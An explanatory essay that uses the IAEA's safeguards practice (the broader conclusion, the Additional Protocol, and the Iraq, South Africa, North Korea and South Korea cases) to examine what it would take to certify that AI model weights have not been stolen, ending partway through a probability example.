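# Certifying the absence of theft: the IAEA's broader conclusion and AI model weights

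## What it takes to certify that nothing has been stolen

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors measure fuel, seal containers and review camera footage, and the agency reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors once a year. For some states, it concludes that all nuclear material in the state, including any the government might have kept secret, remained in peaceful activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion. It drew the conclusion for 75 states for 2025, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the Board.

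Companies that build artificial intelligence also hold something outsiders want, the weights of their trained models. A model's weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a model were dangerous in the wrong hands, a government might want someone to certify that no one has stolen the model's weights.

The IAEA's broader conclusion and a claim that a model's weights have not been stolen are both claims about absence. An inspector can refute them by finding, for example, a kilogram of undeclared plutonium or a copy of the weights on a stranger's server, but no single find can establish either claim, because each also covers the places where nobody looked.

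### True lists and full lists

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, describes them as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not end up in weapons, and reports that the agency applies them in 192 states. The checks start from a state's declaration of what it has. The declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state had to declare.

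A list can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a court orders a man who is getting divorced to list his bank accounts. He lists three, and his wife's lawyer writes to the three banks, which each confirm the balance he gave. The list is correct, but it is incomplete because he left off a fourth account abroad. The lawyer could not have found that account by writing only to the banks on the list.

The list is correct if every entry matches reality, which the lawyer can establish by checking each one. It is complete if it includes every account he was obliged to list, but she does not know what all those accounts are. An honest man with three accounts and a dishonest man with four could submit identical lists, so she could not tell them apart by reading the list more carefully.

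Reading the list can't prove that it is complete, though it can sometimes prove that it isn't, for instance if one of the three banks sends money every month to an account number that appears nowhere else. To learn more, the lawyer has to look at evidence outside the list, such as tax returns that record interest, or spending that three modest balances could not have paid for. She can get some of this evidence only if the husband signs a release.

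Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, called it the "completeness problem" in an article for the agency (2003). He wrote that the agency used to verify that a state's first report was correct and then carry on with the "tacit assumption" that it was also complete. The agency stopped assuming this in the early 1990s, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Since then its analysts have compared states' declarations with whatever else they can learn, including from satellite images, trade journals and third parties.

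Hooper added that dealing with the problem effectively requires a high level of co-operation from the state. But a government with something to hide controls much of the evidence that would expose it.

### The treaty and the two agreements

The inspectors' powers come from three legal texts. The oldest is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The five members that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to pass nuclear weapons on. The other members promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

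A member in this larger group carries out the second promise by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, modeled on a text that the Board approved in 1971. The agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The IAEA (2022) explains in its *Safeguards Glossary* that this includes material the state has not declared.

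The agency always had the legal right to ask about completeness, but for many years it made little use of that right. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. In March 1995 the Board restated that the system should verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". But under the comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors had too little information about the rest of a country, and too little access to it, to verify completeness.

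The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on a 1997 model text, fills much of the gap. A state that accepts it reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also gives inspectors "complementary access", sometimes at short notice, to places beyond those that routine inspection covers. The IAEA told its General Conference that by the middle of 2025, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement in force also had an Additional Protocol.

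The agency draws the broader conclusion only for states with both the comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force. For states without the protocol, it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Having both agreements in force is not enough, because the agency must also complete its evaluation of the state. By the EU's count, another 63 states had both in force for 2025 but were still being evaluated, which does not imply that the agency had found anything wrong.

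### What a thief of model weights gets

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers improve. The weights are the final values of those numbers. In its report on securing weights, the US research organisation RAND defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

The weights file of a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, and two terabytes if each is stored in two. Leading companies mostly don't publish their parameter counts, but a trillion is a reasonable order of magnitude, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI openly released a model of about that size, Kimi K2, in 2025. A file that size fits on a portable hard drive. It is very large compared with ordinary office traffic but small compared with what a data centre handles.

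A thief who steals a model's weights gains mainly by not having to pay for training. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's report, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and Nevo expected training costs to keep rising fast. By comparison, he said, running a finished model in 2024 usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and must know the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but Nevo thought these were small obstacles compared with producing the weights. He is probably right about a thief who wants to ask the model a few thousand questions, but one who wants to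 serve millions of customers still has to get enough chips to run it.

The owner also loses control over how the model behaves. A company that sells access can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, and it trains the model to refuse certain requests. It can't monitor or cut off someone who runs the file on his own machines, and that person can train the refusals away.

Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo said that depends on the purpose. In economic competition between countries, a stolen model does lose value over time, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, it makes no difference that a better one comes out a few months later.

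Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of model weights out of their owner's control. People often mention it together with distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A distiller sends the original model many questions, collects the answers and trains his own model to give similar ones. He never touches the weights, so he still pays for training and ends up with an imitation, while a thief gets the original. The evidence differs too, because a model's answers leave the company's systems all day as part of normal business, while the weights should leave only when the company moves them on purpose. A certificate of no theft would not cover distillation, and a rival product that sounds like the original doesn't by itself show that anyone took the weights.

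### Who would ask for a certificate

A regulator might ask whether a model's weights have been stolen because, if officials accepted the model as safe on the basis of its refusals and monitoring, that reasoning fails once an outsider has a copy. The company would also want to know before deciding what to tell its customers or whether to train a stronger model on the same systems.

The request could also come from a rival state. Suppose two governments agree to keep the most capable models within a few guarded sites. Each would worry that a copy of one of the other's models had reached a third country, or that the other government had secretly taken a copy and reported it as stolen.

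The parallel with safeguards weakens here. A state inspected by the IAEA may be hiding something, but it knows the truth. An AI company may have had its weights stolen without noticing, so it can honestly list every copy it knows of and still be wrong. The party asking for the certificate may also be the most likely thief, and letting its inspectors near the systems that hold the weights would give it a new way to steal them.

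The nuclear rules partly cover theft. In the IAEA's glossary, diversion under a comprehensive agreement includes the removal of material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to show that missing material went into a bomb. An honest inventory will reveal that uranium has been taken from a store. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner's inventory is still correct.

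### Three statements about absence

A certificate that nothing has been stolen could be based on any of three claims that are easy to confuse: that no sign of theft was found, that theft is unlikely, or that no theft occurred.

The statement "we found no sign of theft" can be true even if a theft occurred, so its value depends on how good the search was. Nevo's account of the SolarWinds attack illustrates this. From 2019, intruders he links to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in software updates from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of organisations. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The intruders then picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity firm FireEye, and went undetected for an estimated 14 months. For most of that time, any of these organisations could have said in good faith that it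 had found no sign of a break-in.

The IAEA does a good deal of work before it uses the same words. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and it bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It does not treat a lack of findings as reassuring where it has not been able to search. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old form of protocol that suspends most checks, and the EU noted that the agency can draw no conclusion at all for these states.

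"It is unlikely" is a statement of probability, and a search alone is not enough to support it. The speaker also needs to estimate how likely the theft was to begin with and how likely the search was to catch it. Nevo gives an example of how to estimate the first. If a company lets 50 employees read the weights, and its chief executive is 98% sure of each of them, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, provided they are independent of one another. That leaves almost two chances in three of a leak. The 98% is an assumption, and Nevo attaches no period of time to it, but the calculation shows that trust in each person can be high while trust in the whole group is low. A company that starts from odds like these needs a very good search before it can call theft "unlikely".

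A treaty partner or regulator would like to be told "it did not happen", and the IAEA's published wording goes that far. *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out when the agency can conclude "that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It must have done enough checking, followed up every anomaly, and found no indication that the state diverted declared material, carried out undeclared production at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere. The conclusion is a flat statement of fact, although it rests on finding no sign to the contrary. According to the agency's own glossary, absolute assurance is not possible and the agency aims at "credible assurances". Read that way, the broader conclusion means that a secret programme is unlikely, though the agency's stated conditions don't include a figure for how unlikely.

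## Iraq, South Africa and North Korea: why correct declarations were not enough

What its inspectors found in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea between 1991 and 1993 led the IAEA to stop assuming that declarations were complete.

### Iraq: the rest of Tuwaitha

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. At the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad it declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and inspectors went there twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalled that the places they visited took up little more than a quarter of the site.

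In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share, typically to around 90% for a bomb. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, one enrichment project occupied three large buildings from 1982 to mid-1987. Another project used calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb, then switched to a cheaper method.

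Iraq moved on to larger calutrons at Tarmiya but had made little progress by the 1991 Gulf War. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives Iraq's own later figures of 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3% at Tarmiya. Together they contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, while the IAEA's rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb is 25 kilograms.

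The inspectors missed the programme because their job was to account for the material Iraq had declared, and that material was in order. The secret programme had its own uranium. Iraq later admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some a by-product of its own fertiliser industry. The inspectors' accounts would have balanced no matter how much of this uranium Iraq enriched a few buildings away.

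The IAEA had foreseen such a case. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that its planners expected any state building a bomb to have some hidden facilities. They designed inspections to catch material passing between those and the declared ones. They also recognised that a state might run an entirely separate programme, but decided that inspectors had no means of observing one. There was a political obstacle too, as an early text called "a kind of international police organization with inspectors roaming around" universally unacceptable. The planners supposed that if another government's spies found something, that government would tell the agency.

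Inspectors gained far wider powers after the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to declare everything it had that could be used in a nuclear weapons programme and to let the IAEA inspect it. On 18 April Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. On 27 April it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that Iraq left out Tarmiya and the sites where it was developing the weapon itself.

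A team of 35 arrived in mid-May. Iraq had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha, wrecked some of them further and scattered debris from elsewhere over the traces. The team found no positive evidence of a secret programme. At Tarmiya, however, it noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made little sense in what Iraq called a transformer factory.

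Other governments then supplied reconnaissance photographs of Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the team had left, and veterans of the American calutron programme studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were calutron magnets. In late June Iraqi guards refused to let a second team into the military camp that held the magnets. They let the team in three days later, but by then the magnets were gone. Three days after that, inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment.

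Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, argued in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the powers that the Additional Protocol later gave them. That seems right for Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see neighbouring buildings. It is less convincing for Tarmiya, because someone first had to suspect the site, and even a team with wider powers than the protocol confers left it in May 1991 with an unanswered question about electricity.

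### South Africa: rebuilding fifteen years of production

South Africa had made highly enriched uranium for years in a plant that no inspector visited. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, brought its safeguards agreement into force on 16 September and sent the IAEA its first inventory on 30 October. The agency's General Conference asked for a check on whether the inventory was complete, so a team of senior inspectors had to reconstruct the history of that production.

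The team set out its method in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The main tool was a balance. An enrichment plant sorts uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so over the plant's lifetime:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over + losses

If South Africa had hidden some of the product, the uranium-235 in the declared product and the depleted uranium would add up to less than the amount in the natural uranium fed into the plant. But the balance is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, and declares 4 kilograms of product enriched to 90%, which contains 3.6. The other 3.5 kilograms should be in the 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.35%. If the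 operators misjudged that concentration by 0.05 percentage points, the balance would be wrong by half a kilogram, about a seventh of the uranium-235 in the declared product.

The managers of South Africa's pilot plant measured the valuable enriched uranium to the standards of the day, but they had no formal programme for controlling measurements of depleted uranium, which was worth little. The team found apparent discrepancies in its balances for this plant and for a larger one that made low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel.

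The team also compared the plant's feed and product registers with transfer records, operating settings and electricity use. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so secretly running the plant for longer would probably have used more electricity than its declared output could explain. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output. The team could make this check only because the records still existed. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. An AI company that had to show where its model weights had been for several years would also need old logs, and it would have them only if it had decided to keep them.

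In September 1992 the IAEA team reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the country had finished six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian nuclear corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

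The inventory that the team had checked already included the uranium from six bombs, but the inspectors had not been told so. As the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, notes, the inventory did not mention the weapons programme, and a list of material can be complete without mentioning one.

The team had also been close to other parts of the programme. In 1992, acting on information it had received, it visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal shed and a concrete ramp, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a device there, but it had completed two shafts for tests in 1976 and 1977. Officials had also mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay. The team did not go there because nothing had been built. The 1993 report describes a site in the same area for a reactor that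 the weapons programme had planned to use to make plutonium and tritium.

After the disclosure, the team went back with nuclear weapons experts. They audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the nuclear corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the devices, and concluded that all of it had come back. They compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with the log books. They also rechecked the pilot plant's balance, going through many thousands of operating records and allowing for chemical losses specific to the plant's design, which made the discrepancy much smaller. They then estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made while it ran, and the result was consistent with the declaration.

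These checks are strong, but South Africa's nuclear corporation supplied almost all the records behind them. Forging fifteen years of registers, plant settings and power data so that they agreed would be very hard, but something small could still have been left out. The state had also destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's speech, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme. The agency wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were right. Hans Blix, then its Director General, later explained the cautious wording when he accepted a ploughshare made from part of a dismantled device. His speech, published by the IAEA as *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*, described the difficulty, "indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in this kind of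 verification.

### North Korea: plutonium with the wrong date

North Korea's agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May it submitted its first inventory, declaring about 100 grams of plutonium. Reactors produce plutonium inside their uranium fuel. To use it in a weapon, chemists must dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, which leaves highly radioactive waste. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

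During their first inspections, the IAEA's staff took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handle freshly purified plutonium. Analysts can date such traces because reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with almost none, and from then on it accumulates at a known rate. Let R be the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. Americium's own decay is slow enough to ignore over a few years, and then

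R = e^(λt) − 1, which gives t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where t is the time since separation and λ is the decay rate of plutonium-241, about 0.048 per year. R is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. In the middle of 1992, plutonium from a single campaign in 1990 should therefore have had a ratio of about 10% wherever the inspectors found it. The ratio does not depend on how much plutonium there is, so a trace on a wipe is enough.

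Dust from two campaigns on the same wipe gives a misleading date somewhere between them, and an incomplete separation, which leaves some americium behind, makes the plutonium look too old. The measurement itself can be quite precise. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) tested a newer version of the technique on reference plutonium with documented separation dates in 1970, and dated one sample to within 22 days of the true date and another to within about six months. For plutonium two years old, a 5% error in the ratio moves the date by about five weeks.

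*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the IAEA's analysts inferred from the wipes that there had been separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. They also found that the plutonium had a different share of plutonium-240 from the plutonium left in the waste. That share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and chemical separation does not change it, so product and waste from the same fuel should have the same share. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be both plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen.

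The analysis could not show how much plutonium was missing. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from an older research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or removed much more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded kilograms. The Yongbyon reactor's whole core would have yielded about 8 kilograms, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019). Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but he warned that such estimates may be high because no analyst wants to guess too low.

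North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor had irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

The missing waste was the easiest thing to look for. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs pointed to two possible stores at Yongbyon. One was a building near the separation plant that had two storeys in early pictures and one in later ones, because somebody had piled earth around the lower floor. IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992, before seeing the photographs, and found what looked like a one-storey military building. The other was an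 outdoor site that North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. It was laid out much like a waste store at Tuwaitha.

The agency first asked for an informal visit, and North Korea put it off. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the clause he relied on, which allows such an inspection when the agency considers the state's information "not adequate" for it to do its job. The IAEA had never demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused access, objecting that both sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. On 25 February the Board called access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance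 and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites during the crisis. In May 1994 the country began unloading the Yongbyon reactor without letting them choose which fuel rods to measure. Measurements of rods from known positions in the core could have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed. By 2 June the operators had unloaded so much of the core that the IAEA could no longer pick out the rods it needed, and Blix wrote that the agency's ability to determine past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

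Antineutrino detectors might also have settled the matter. Reactors emit antineutrinos, and no practical shield can stop them. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke calculated in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) that, with the access the IAEA actually had, such detectors would have revealed a second core with very high confidence. However, they made this calculation almost twenty years later, and nobody had such a detector at Yongbyon.

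### What the Board changed

The Board of Governors began to change the rules while these cases were still open. In February 1992 it affirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places. It also asked states to provide designs for new nuclear facilities as soon as they decided to build them, instead of the usual 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A year later it endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting exports and imports of nuclear material and some equipment, which might have drawn attention to purchases like Iraq's.

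North Korea's refusal exposed a weakness in special inspections. The agency has to suspect a particular place before it can request one, and if the state refuses, the Board can do little except report it to the Security Council. Special inspections remain in the rules, but the agency did not demand one in Syria after Israel bombed a hidden reactor there in 2007.

In 1993 the IAEA's staff started a broader reform, Programme 93+2, named for their plan to finish it in two years, before the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Volunteer states helped them test new techniques, including the analysis of tiny particles collected on wipes, which had worked well in Iraq. After the Board restated its position on completeness in March 1995, the staff divided their proposals into two parts, according to whether the agency needed new legal authority for them.

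The agency could adopt the measures in Part 1 under its existing agreements. They included wipe samples where inspectors already had access, unannounced inspections at declared facilities, questions about closed plants, and wider use of open sources and satellite images.

Part 2 contained the wider reporting and access measures that later went into the Additional Protocol. The comprehensive agreement covers nuclear material, and its routine inspections take place where the state has reported some. A workshop that makes enrichment equipment but has never held uranium falls outside its reporting rules, although it may be the earliest sign of a secret programme. The agency could not require states to report such workshops, or to open them routinely to inspectors, unless they consented to a new agreement.

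A committee of member states negotiated the text during 1996 and 1997, and the Board approved the model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

### Did the original agreements cover undeclared material?

Some governments, including Iran, and some legal scholars have argued that the comprehensive agreement only allowed the agency to verify declared material. The Part 2 list seems to support them, since the agency would hardly have needed a new legal text if it already had the authority to look for hidden material.

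They can also point to the agreement's wording and to past practice. Paragraph 28 of the 1971 model text defines the objective as detecting the diversion of material "from peaceful nuclear activities", which sounds like material already under safeguards. The agreement's detailed procedures rely mostly on reports that the state submits, and for twenty years the agency checked little else. Christensen and colleagues, who have no stake in the legal dispute, say the old system could confirm only correctness, though they add in a footnote that special inspections could in principle have tested completeness.

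The reply starts from paragraph 2 of the same model agreement, which extends the agency's right and obligation to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state and does not limit them to declared material. Carlson and colleagues point out that paragraph 28 is in the part of the text on procedures, so they read it as the aim of those procedures and not as a limit on the obligation in paragraph 2.

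Two other clauses fit this reading better than the critics'. One allows the Board to act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion of material "required to be safeguarded", and material is still required to be safeguarded if the state fails to report it. The other, on special inspections, allows the agency to look beyond the places it routinely visits when the state's information is inadequate. It would be odd for the drafters to include that power if the state's own list determined what the agency could examine.

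The drafting history also suggests that the duty covers undeclared material. Older safeguards agreements covered particular reactors or shipments of fuel, and a state could lawfully keep other material outside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on all material in peaceful use, so the Board set up a committee in 1970 to write a new kind of agreement. Nearly 50 states took part, and they finished on 10 March 1971 after 82 meetings. If the new agreements covered only declared material, a state could still have kept material outside safeguards by not declaring it, much as it could under the older ones.

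The history is less helpful on how hard the agency was meant to look. The early text that dismissed the idea of inspectors roaming around sovereign states was describing what governments then expected, and it assumed that nobody had suggested anything else. So the critics have a fair point about the methods that states had in mind in 1971. But that does not exempt undeclared material, and member states did not treat it as exempt in the early 1990s. The General Conference asked for a check on completeness in South Africa in 1991, and the Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, when the comprehensive agreement was the only one that either country had.

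## South Korea: how the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion

The Additional Protocol gave inspectors a way to look for what a state had left out of its declarations, but it set no standard for when they had looked hard enough. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for a state in 1999, and it now follows a set procedure every year. South Korea is a useful example because its scientists had done nuclear work that the government had not reported.

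South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 14 November 1975. The country signed an Additional Protocol in June 1999 and brought it into force on 19 February 2004. By November 2004 the IAEA had learned of four kinds of unreported work, which it described to its Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). In June 2008 it announced the broader conclusion for South Korea, covering 2007.

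| Unreported work | When | Amount | How the agency learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment test | 1979–81 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide, enriched only to 0.72% | Published sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel | Wipe samples |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | About 200 mg, enriched to 10.2% on average | South Korea's own declaration |

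### A longer list from the state

The procedure starts with the expanded declaration that the protocol requires. The declaration covers every building on the state's nuclear sites, as well as fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is involved.

South Korea submitted its first such declaration on 23 August 2004. In it, the government told the agency it had discovered in June that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. In this method, operators evaporate uranium metal and shine laser light through the vapour. The light is tuned to strip electrons from uranium-235 atoms but not uranium-238 atoms, and an electric field then pulls the charged atoms onto a collector.

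The scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a peak of 77%. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as enough for a bomb. South Korea said that about 14 scientists took part and that only the institute's president had authorised the work.

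The agency asked to visit this laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea refused both times, which it was free to do because the laboratory had no declared nuclear material and the visits were voluntary. Inspectors visited in March 2004, after the protocol came into force, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It also continued to insist that the laser research used no nuclear material.

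The protocol may have prompted South Korea's admission. The government said it had made the discovery itself, and that may be true. But officials had a strong reason to question their scientists, because they had to submit a formal list and knew that inspectors would soon be wiping surfaces in that laboratory. The list still left out some of the work in which South Korean laboratories had turned uranium compounds into metal, and the agency learned of that work only through its inspections.

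### Visits and wipe samples

Inspectors use complementary access to test such a list. Under the model protocol they can go anywhere on a nuclear site, and to other places the state has declared, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. They may look around, measure radiation and take samples. The state may shield trade secrets, provided that the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit. The protocol forbids them to work through the whole declaration mechanically, so they have to pick the places where a visit is most likely to be informative.

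Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces and analysing the dust. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away. Analysts measure the isotopes in these particles and use computer models to compare them with what the declared work there should have produced.

In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles from the hot cells of a research reactor in Seoul that nothing South Korea had declared could explain. Hot cells are shielded chambers where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The particles were depleted uranium that had spent a short time in a reactor, and they contained plutonium.

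The agency was slow to follow this up because sampling hot cells was new to it and it treated the result with caution. It raised the finding with South Korea only in December 1999, and South Korea did not acknowledge having separated any plutonium. Another set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the agency asked again that December. On 31 March 2004, six weeks after the protocol took effect, South Korea admitted the experiment.

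South Korean scientists had put a small assembly of five fuel pins, containing about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, into the reactor for 82 days in 1981. In April and May 1982 they dissolved it and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea later estimated that the fuel had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. South Korea's inventory of 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as in the reactor, and in 1983 the country reported it as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

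The agency could find the particles without the Additional Protocol because the reactor was a declared facility, where inspectors could take wipes under the measures the agency had adopted in 1995. At the laser laboratory, the agency made no progress until the protocol was in force. The agency's method also depends on nuclear work shedding dust, whereas copying a file of model weights leaves no physical residue.

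Inspectors can't answer every question by sampling either. South Korea said it had made the uranium metal in two laboratories and dismantled both in 1994. Its records matched this account, and inspectors verified the 133 kilograms that remained, but the agency could not confirm how much the laboratories had made. South Korea also said that some of its uranium came from a former coal mine at Goesan, but the samples were depleted uranium, which does not come from mines.

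### Three streams of information

Analysts then compare these results with everything else the agency knows about the country. This information comes from the state, the agency's own checks and other sources (IAEA, *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, 2014).

Most of the agency's information, by volume, comes from states. In 2014 it was receiving around 700,000 entries a year in states' accounting reports, and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. Much of the checking is comparing one document with another. If one state reports sending uranium abroad, the receiving state should report its arrival. If two states do research together, their declarations should agree. The agency also compares states' reported stocks of depleted uranium with its own directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use the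 metal as shielding.

The agency's own checks produce measurements, samples and camera footage. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to a video that Xinhua described.

The other sources include scientific papers, patents, company websites, trade journals and satellite images. Other governments also pass on information, such as intelligence or reports of export orders they have refused. The agency describes this third-party material as a very small but sometimes important part of its information.

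Each of the three streams revealed some of the work in South Korea. The state's declaration revealed the laser enrichment, and the wipes had already revealed the plutonium. The agency learned of the chemical enrichment test by asking about something it had seen in published sources. In October 2004 South Korea confirmed that its scientists had tried between 1979 and 1981 to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. They had aimed for 3% enrichment but barely exceeded the natural level. An agency that relied on any one stream would have missed at least two of the four kinds of work.

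### Mapping the routes to a bomb

The agency can't search a whole country, so it works out where a search would matter most. For each state with a comprehensive agreement, its analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon and break each one into steps. The agency calls this acquisition path analysis.

Its 2014 document gives the example of a state that has declared a plant for converting uranium and a research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, and separate the plutonium in a secret laboratory. The agency would set four tasks, one for each step. The first and third steps take place at declared facilities, where inspectors already go. The agency has to look for the other two through sources such as satellite images, trade data and complementary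 access.

South Korea's experiment in 1981 and 1982 followed the last part of this route on a tiny scale. The country had reported the fuel assembly and its irradiation in the research reactor, but not the chemical separation afterwards.

Breaking a route into steps helps the agency because a state has to complete all of them, while the agency needs to notice only one. Suppose a route has four steps and the agency has a 20% chance of noticing each, independently of the others. Its chance of noticing at least one is

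1 − (1 − 0.2)^4 ≈ 59%.

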